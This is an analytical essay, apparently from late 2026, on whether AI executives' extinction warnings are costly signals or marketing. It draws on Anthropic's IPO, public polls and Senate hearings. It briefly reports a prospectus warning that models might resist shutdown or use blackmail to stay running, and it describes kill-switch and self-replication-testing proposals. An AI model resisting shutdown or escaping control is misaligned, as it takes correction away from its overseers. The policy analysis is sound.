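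The marketing explanation fits half of Hubinger's post. Saying "our technology is extremely powerful" may attract investors, but "we have no plan for controlling what we intend to build" is a strange thing to tell them. Courts give extra weight to what people admit against their own interest, and Hubinger's second statement is that kind of admission. He kept his job and whatever shares he had, though, so he gave up far less than Coxon did. His post was also not a securitizing move, because it did not request action.

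Hubinger's post put Anthropic in a difficult legal position. The State of AI explains that if the company repeated his view in its prospectus, the document investors rely on when they buy new shares, it would give evidence to every future plaintiff. If the company said less, a senior employee would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation.

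These disclosures are weak evidence, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Their emphasis is more informative. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling AI as a routine problem. He also reports that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. Amodei had named this process, AI helping to build the next AI, as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. The company's message to investors therefore differed from its leader's message to the public, in the direction one would expect from the self-interest argument.

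In "Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of 28 July, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder compares the request to asking for a working brake and adds that the signatories disagree with one another. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company.

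The signatories said they turned to the government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A company that slows down alone falls behind, while one that races gets ahead if its rivals slow down and keeps up if they don't. An outside authority that could make every company slow down together would remove the disadvantage of slowing down.

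The letter would therefore let companies be cautious without giving up much, which is sensible policy but makes signing it weak evidence of an executive's concern. An executive who promises to slow down if all his competitors do has given up very little, and one who expects them never to agree has given up nothing. Ordinary staff risked little by signing once their own bosses had signed. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatures, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. So many anonymous signatures suggest that some employees still saw a risk in signing, although people also hide their names for other reasons.

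In a letter that The Hill reported on in 2024, AI company employees asked for protection from agreements that barred them from criticizing their employers. They said that whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. This protection would have made future warnings from inside the companies more believable, since staff who cannot criticize their employers cannot credibly vouch for them either.

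In his September essay, Amodei writes that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argues, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so extra time has become useful.

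His most definite prediction was that within six to 12 months, a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far short of extinction, although he expected the potential damage to keep growing. He immediately committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Banks already accept supervisors on similar terms.

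In November he went further and asked for legislation. Mynavi News reports that the new elements include a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model can help improve its successor, and legal power for the authorities to stop training or release. Anthropic voluntarily began a 14-day version of the wait. It is also moving staff to safety work, more than 100 according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks.

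Tech Trenches makes the best case against treating the postponement as a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models ten days before the listing. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

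This is a serious weakness, because people cannot be persuaded by a sacrifice they cannot observe. Coxon's lost shares were a simple fact that his former employer could have denied. The delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to prosecution. But how much Anthropic gave up by delaying depends on a schedule that only Anthropic knows. Amodei concedes the general point in the November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

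The same newsletter mentions that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later estimated that this gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Holding back a finished product for four months is a larger and more visible sacrifice than waiting six weeks before a training run, but it received much less attention. That is hard to explain if the company delays models mainly for publicity.

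### The day the shares rose 15.9%

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later the company announced the delay, and ABC News reports that the shares closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45. A critic may question whether the delay was a sacrifice, since the owners became richer.

MSCI, whose indexes many investment funds copy, was also adding the company at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy its shares. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and more than twice that at the close, which fits index buying but could also mean that investors took a day to digest the news. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) adds that several banks had just recommended the shares, and that bargain hunters had bought them after the price fell below the $83 at which the company first sold them. It also suggests that the essay reassured some investors about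 Anthropic's discipline in developing models.

Anthropic's share price was already swinging sharply before Amodei published his November essay. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* reports a first trade at $111.50, a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, after a rise of 8.3% on the day Nasdaq announced that the company would join its main index. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a gain of roughly 11% on the Friday before the essay. By that evening the shares were 24% above their low.

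One market reaction does seem to come from the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as this passage drew attention. Those investors treated a safety essay as news about how capable the product was, much as Bender's 2023 complaint would suggest.

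Even if the essay caused the entire 15.9% rise, that would not show why Amodei wrote it. A cynical chief executive would expect talk of safety to please investors, and so would a sincere one who believes in a race to the top, since the idea is that the market rewards good behaviour.

The rise in the share price does weaken one argument in Amodei's favour, because his supporters cannot point to money that he and the other owners lost as proof of sacrifice. They have to rely on less visible losses, such as lost time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business, so an essay that improves it may offset part of the financial cost of a delay.

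The founders' share sales don't settle the matter either. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares at the offer price when the company listed, so they gained from the later rise only on the shares they kept. According to EconoTimes, up to 303 million previously restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, so their holders had a reason to care about the share price in the weeks before.

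A one-day fall in the price would have proved equally little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, notes that Alexandr Wang's warning came in the week when the Nasdaq index lost all its gains for 2026, but this does not show that Wang is honest. Evidence that could separate the two explanations would have to come from a time when caution is clearly expensive. If a rival released a much better model in January and Anthropic still kept its training run on hold, and outside evaluators confirmed the pause, the self-interest explanation would be hard to defend.

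### Leaders who warn and leaders who hold back

Some AI leaders do not issue warnings, which suggests that warnings are not simply good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign the May 2023 statement, and in 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a view Amodei has denied holding.

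Huang, who makes the self-interest argument, has interests of his own. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a general slowdown would reduce its sales. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, has given away many of its models, and would gain little from strict licensing of frontier models. A listener who discounts Amodei's alarm because it may be profitable should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason. Nvidia also became one of the world's most valuable companies without raising alarm about AI, so fear is clearly not the only way to sell the technology.

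Each leader's public position thus roughly matches what his company sells. The match could mean that interests shape beliefs, or that people choose companies that suit what they already believe, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI to found a company whose selling point is safety. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out the simplest version of the critics' case, that warning is profitable for every company.

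Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, does not quite fit the pattern. In a post on 22 November 2026, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year would matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only question left.

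Common Dreams places Wang's post in the context of a claim from a rival company. The previous week, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. The claim was still unverified. A company that fears it is falling behind has a reason to want its leading rivals to slow down, and Wang's follow-up served Meta's interests. He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months, and noted that Zuckerberg wanted all AI developers to spend most of their computing power on serving customers instead of on AI that improves itself. Meta would find that easier than most because it has billions of users.

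Wang's post is therefore a weak costly signal, though he may well have meant it. As a securitizing move, it includes a threat and a deadline but no exceptional measure. Within hours, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari and Senator Sanders both responded by proposing such measures, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A securitizing move can evidently have several authors, with an insider raising the alarm and an elected politician demanding the measures.

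Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. He also thought the public debate had followed the AI industry's lead for too long. This second objection would apply even if every company leader were sincere, because it concerns who should decide. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an international agreement with China, which he said would take power away from industry leaders.

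## Whether the public accepted the claim

Fithian's complaint that the public debate has followed the AI industry's lead assumes that people have been listening. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September 2026, had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. It is harder to establish whether they accepted what they heard, partly because a securitizing actor needs more than one kind of acceptance.

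### Moral support and formal support

In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), Balzacq distinguished moral support from formal support. The general public can give moral support, which is agreement that a threat is real and that somebody should act against it. Formal support is a decision to authorize the measure, such as a vote in a parliament or the UN Security Council, and can come only from an institution with the power to act.

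Balzacq thought that leaders usually seek both formal and moral support, since a government that ignores its voters loses credibility, but that moral support alone is not enough. Blair invaded Iraq with only formal support. The AI warnings could win moral support but not formal support. Members of the public cannot halt a training run or ratify a treaty, however many of them fear extinction, and their opinion matters mainly because legislators have to face them at elections.

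Polls on moral support often measure only whether people accept the claim about the threat, not whether they accept the proposed response. Someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity but still wants companies to keep building it accepts the claim and rejects the response.

### What the pollsters asked

In the table below, the share of Americans who see AI as a threat to human survival ranges from 16% to 73%, largely because pollsters asked different questions. YouGov asked about the end of the human race in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds* (De Gent, 2023) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from a month later, which asked about a threat to civilization. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people had to choose among possible causes of extinction, and two months later Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked whether AI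 was likely to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey by the magazine The Argument.

Four polls came out in September 2026, after the posts by Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the one for Politico. The others are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Below, only words in quotation marks are the pollster's own.

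| Pollster and date | Sample (US) | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 adults | Whether AI could threaten civilization | 61% agreed |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% picked AI |
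| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% thought it likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
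| CBS News, published 18 September 2026 | Adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they do not |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

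The Argument's 27% is about half of Yahoo/YouGov's 53%. Part of the gap may come from wording, since someone who expects AI to wreck civilization but leave survivors could answer yes to "destroy humanity" and no to "extinct". Part may also come from timing and sampling, since the surveys were seven months apart and drew on different populations. Still, the literal claim of extinction seems to have convinced far fewer people than the headlines suggest. The CBS and Reuters/Ipsos questions of September 2026 did not mention extinction, so someone thinking only of fraud and lost jobs could express worry in answer to both.

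People rank AI below other dangers when asked to compare them. In August 2025, 55% of YouGov's respondents chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid, all ahead of AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, found that only about 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause. The May 2023 statement had placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the public ranked it well below both. Most people still agreed with the statement itself. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI, 70% of voters agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It was easy to agree because the question did not ask them to rank that risk against other priorities.

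### Whether the warnings changed anyone's mind

A majority already saw the danger before September 2026, so the September polls cannot show that the new warnings caused the belief. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* reports that 61% agreed in a Reuters/Ipsos poll more than three years earlier, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The rise from 53% in October 2025 to 63% in September 2026 is not evidence of growing alarm either, because Politico counted people who saw a "moderate" risk, a lower bar than thinking the outcome likely. Only 37% of its respondents called the risk significant or almost certain.

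Earlier warnings may have had some effect. The 2023 polls followed the pause letter, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll also followed Hinton's departure from Google. But people had been watching films about machines that kill people for decades, and no pollster in the table asked the question before the letter came out.

To detect a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question before and after the warning. Two did so in 2026, though they asked about AI in general. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The September posts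 may have alarmed people, but they did not noticeably worsen opinions of AI, which were already poor.

YouGov came closer to a proper test in April 2023, when it randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders' open letter and their fear of "profound risks", and 60% when it also mentioned critics who thought the letter overstated the risks.

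The difference between 57% and 61% is the apparent effect of mentioning the leaders' warning. With about 333 people in each group, a gap of up to seven or eight points could arise by chance, so the true effect may be zero. Many respondents had probably already heard of the letter, which would make the three versions more alike in practice than they look. The test gives no sign that naming the experts or mentioning their critics changed many people's views.

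### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics fear that the warnings persuade people so well that they draw attention away from harms AI products already cause, which was the third premise of the self-interest argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025.

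Researchers ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then reported how much various risks of AI worried them.

People who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms such as bias in AI systems, which suggests that extinction talk did not distract them. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. Similarly, in a YouGov survey on technology in general, 41% were concerned that some technology will end the human race, compared with 84% concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy.

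The result is good evidence against the critics' premise about what ordinary people worry about, but it does not settle Calo's version, which concerned money and the attention of institutions. People filling in a survey can raise one worry without lowering another, whereas a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a research funder has a fixed budget. Testing Calo's claim would mean tracking where hearings, grants and news coverage went after the warnings. Participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, whereas over months of coverage, repeated stories about extinction might gradually displace others.

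Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read different headlines, so their experiments, unlike the polls, could test whether the headlines changed people's opinions. Warnings of catastrophe can evidently make members of the public more worried about it, at least for a few minutes. But the machine-learning researchers in Field's study hardly changed their opinions after reading a passage, perhaps because their views were more settled to begin with.

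### Accepting the claim and distrusting the speaker

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have held both views. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust in these leaders and only 3% had a lot.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory's second facilitating condition, that a speaker's authority helps the claim. One explanation is that people accepted the claim from somebody else, such as Hinton or a resigning employee, and ignored the chief executives. Another is that distrust increases fear, because people have more reason to fear a powerful technology if they think reckless or greedy people are building it. In that case, a chief executive's poor reputation makes his warning more believable, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not anticipate.

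Quinnipiac's poll gives the second explanation some support. In it, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Hubinger and Hinton warn mainly that nobody will be able to control the systems, so part of the public has accepted that there is a danger to humanity but has a different danger in mind.

About half of the Americans Politico polled thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing, the harshest form of the self-interest argument. Many others presumably think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them to be in charge.

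Trust was already low before the September warnings. In May 2026, 78% of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Semafor reported a Bentley University and Gallup finding that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The warnings therefore can't be the main cause of the distrust, and they did not end it.

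In the cases securitization theorists usually study, an audience that accepts the threat gives more power to the person who announced it, as Parliament did for Blair. Americans who accept the AI threat, however, want to give power to someone other than the companies. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

### What "concerned" commits anyone to

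People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about extinction and do nothing about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, the pollsters asked about nine possible causes of extinction. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Before naming any cause, the pollsters asked about human extinction in general, and 43% were concerned, compared with 46% for extinction by AI. Anyone concerned about extinction by AI should also be concerned about extinction in general, so the AI figure should not be higher, and naming a cause evidently prompts people to worry.

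But the answers seem to be more than polite replies to an alarming question, because concern varied with use of AI tools. Among people who never used them, 37% were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. Age may explain part of the gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

The Argument's survey is the best evidence of how much the belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction matters to voters. Of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed, 27% held this belief, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. One voter in four held the belief without naming AI, so more than nine in ten of those who held it considered two other issues more important.

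The title of Jain's article is too harsh in describing these voters as not caring. A voter may think extinction is likely in a hundred years but worry more about the rent due on Friday. She may also doubt that any politician could prevent extinction, and so see no point in ranking it first. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little hint of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. The survey also predates the September warnings, and AI may have risen in voters' rankings since then.

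Whatever the reason for the ranking, it matters for securitization theory because Stritzel counts priority as one mark of a security claim, and most people who believe the claim about extinction risk do not give it priority.

People are more committed when they choose a policy, since the question then mentions a cost or an alternative. Support shrinks as the proposed measure becomes more drastic:

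- 86% told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development.
- 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% a bad thing.
- 48% told Politico that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue.
- 30% told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred slowing down.

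CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This preference fits risk grammar, in which people manage a hazard, better than threat grammar. Demand for ordinary regulation began before the September warnings. In February and March 2026, 65% of the 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The public would also give up some national advantage for safety. When Reuters/Ipsos asked respondents in September which should come first, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

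Democrats and Republicans differ less over the danger of AI than over what to do about it. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. Yet Harris voters favoured a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by only 44% to 40%. By then Trump had dismissed the warnings and Senator Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence, so party loyalty may have affected people's views on policy more than their fear of AI.

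Americans could vote on their concerns about AI in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's view that its results "signal an emerging tech-skeptical realignment of American politics". But the AI grievance that affected candidates most directly was local. Reuters reported before the vote that noise from new data centres was angering neighbours and putting pressure on politicians. In an Associated Press poll, about 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centres, and many worried about water supplies and electricity prices. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as "two distinct channels of opposition". If that is right, a candidate could win by opposing a data centre without votes from people who expected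 human extinction, so the victory would be poor evidence that the public had accepted the extinction claim.

Voters who wanted to act on their fear of extinction had no obvious party to choose. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to handle the issue. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development but few agreed on who should regulate it. Calls for federal action before the election came from people as far apart politically as Sanders and Steve Bannon, so these voters could not tell from a candidate's party what that candidate would do about the risk.

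## Whether lawmakers and governments accepted the claim

Only lawmakers and governments can give the warnings what Balzacq called formal support. Their statements about a danger need careful reading, because a senator may quote a scientist's warning out of belief, to press a witness, or to get news coverage.

### Four steps towards acceptance

A vote is the clearest sign of formal support, but counting only votes would put a senator who shrugs at the warnings in the same class as one who wants a ban. It helps to grade officials' responses in four steps:

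1. Repeating the claim: an official quotes the warning, usually as somebody else's.
2. Endorsing it: the official says in his or her own voice that AI may end humanity.
3. Calling for exceptional action, such as a halt to work that is lawful today.
4. Using formal power to impose such a measure.

An official's action counts as acceptance of the extinction claim only when that claim is the reason for it. A legislator may vote to license AI models because of fraud, without considering extinction. A minister may also believe in the danger without wanting any unusual measures.

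| Audience | Date | Highest step reached on the extinction claim |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | May 2023 | Repeated it, but took it to be about jobs |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | July 2023 | Endorsed it |
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | June and July 2023 | Endorsed it, cautiously |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | September 2023 | Repeated it |
| Rishi Sunak, British Prime Minister | October 2023 | Repeated it |
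| Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None; they wrote of "catastrophic" harm |
| Chinese government | 2021 onwards | None; it wrote of keeping AI under human control |
| Dozens of members of Congress | September 2026 | Anything from repeating it to calling for exceptional action |
| President Donald Trump | September 2026 | None; he rejected it |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | December 2026 | Called for exceptional action |

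### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The claim came up in the US Senate two weeks before the one-sentence statement. A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, heard testimony on how to oversee AI from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing the industry. Readers can follow the claim from one speaker to the next in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

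Blumenthal raised extinction risk himself, quoting a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he described as his own biggest nightmare, as he had in his opening remarks.

Altman did not correct him. He replied that GPT-4 would automate some jobs and create better ones, and that people should think of it as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery described IBM's training courses. Marcus then returned to the original question, telling the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman responded that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He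 did not mention extinction in that answer, but two weeks later he signed a statement that mentioned it.

Securitization theorists usually ask whether an audience accepts or rejects a claim. Blumenthal did neither, because he took the warning about extinction to be about unemployment. His reading is understandable, since a threat to "the continued existence of humanity" can sound like a figure of speech to a politician, and his constituents already feared losing their jobs.

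Altman's silence about extinction is harder to explain. The question invited an answer about jobs, and he may just have given one. He may also have been reluctant to discuss human extinction under oath as the head of a company with a product to sell. Either way, the exchange fits badly with the view that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products, since Altman passed up an excellent chance to do so.

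Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the possibility of everyone's death more directly. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety tests, for example of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. The danger Kennedy described came from reckless or malicious people, so even here no senator was asking about machines that escape everyone's control.

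The senators were more interested in licensing than in the threat of extinction. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued that because nobody can build a nuclear reactor without permission, nobody should build powerful AI without a licence that an agency can revoke. Altman and Marcus agreed, while Montgomery thought existing regulators could handle most AI regulation. A securitizing actor might ask for licensing, but Graham reached the idea by discussing faulty ladders, the right to sue and social media.

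Senators of both parties repeatedly cited social media as a precedent. Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Graham, Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn all said in some form that Congress had acted too late on it, which gave them a reason to hurry that was unrelated to extinction. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, also said that the Senate was not made for rapid change and that its purpose was to "slow things down, take a harder look at it", which securitization theorists would recognize as a defence of normal politics.

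Afterwards, the office of Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a summary, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), whose headline highlighted election integrity and company liability. The headline did not mention Hawley's question about whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, is an example of how easily urgency about AI can be mistaken for acceptance of the extinction claim. Roll Call's *Experts say AI poses ‘extinction’ level of risk* (2023) described the one-sentence statement, remarked that Schumer "appears to have heard the message", and quoted him saying there was "no time for waste or delay or sitting back". But Schumer said this on 18 May, 12 days before the statement came out, so he cannot have been responding to it. In the same remarks, he also warned against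 moving so fast that Congress passed flawed legislation.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again ten weeks later, after the extinction statement had become public. All three witnesses, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. The transcript is in a second volume with the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

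This time Blumenthal endorsed the claim without reinterpreting it. He told the witnesses that they had given "objective, fact-based views" of dangers that included "potentially even human extinction". He imagined an AI system that resisted every attempt to turn it off and another that developed a pandemic virus on its own, and he insisted that such things were no longer science fiction.

Blumenthal listed extinction alongside an ordinary economic harm, saying, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs." Of the proposed pause, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with too few sheriffs. He wanted an agency with real enforcement power, licences for high-risk development, outside testing, and research into countermeasures against AI that escapes control, all of which Congress could create by ordinary legislation. His position is close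 to Corry's risk grammar because he thought the worst outcome was possible and wanted to govern the conditions that might lead to it.

The change between the two hearings may be partly due to the statement, since Blumenthal mentioned that many other experts had spoken of an existential threat. But the witnesses were also different. The most prominent one in May steered the discussion towards jobs, while two of the three in July had come to talk about losing control of AI. The transcripts cannot show which mattered more.

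The witnesses did not all press the extinction claim equally hard. Amodei divided the risks into three groups: bias and misinformation, which were already present; misuse of AI in science, which would come next; and the more distant possibility that autonomous models "might threaten humanity". He focused his opening remarks on the second group, particularly AI that could, within two to three years, fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He called this "a grave threat to U.S. national security". Amodei had just signed a statement with humanity as its referent object, but he presented the senators with a threat to the United States, probably because he thought they were more likely to act on it.

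Russell recalled that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and said humanity had responded as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and got an out-of-office reply. He proposed requiring developers to build in a kill switch that operates if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and requiring companies to withdraw products that broke the rules from the market. He expected the threat of withdrawal to push companies to understand their own systems. He modeled his approach on nuclear engineering, where by his account the tolerated frequency of a major core accident had fallen from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million.

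Bengio told the senators that, by his calculation, good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculation at the hearing, and the figure means little without a starting probability. Still, it implies that competent legislators could largely prevent catastrophe by legislating, without suspending anything.

Senator Josh Hawley heard the same testimony but kept to his own concerns. He said the "true nightmare" would be AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations. He asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and Kenyan contractors who had cleaned up ChatGPT's training material for $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Hawley's office, lists those topics.

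Press coverage and a forum post suggested more acceptance of the extinction claim than Hawley's own staff found. WKBN, an Ohio television station, reported in *Senate committee searches for first-ever AI regulations* that the lawmakers had warned AI could "even end humanity", but quoted only Blumenthal on urgency and Hawley on Big Tech. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about existential risk, a post called *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai x* (the "x" is short for existential) described the hearing as having focused on that risk "a surprising amount".

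### Congress in September 2026

Three years later, a resignation produced the reaction that the hearings had not. Jacob Coxon published his post on Tuesday 8 September 2026, and his former colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action.

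"Urgent action" covered very different requests:

- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to make developers build in a kill switch that a person can operate.
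- Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.
- Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who shares Lieu's bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

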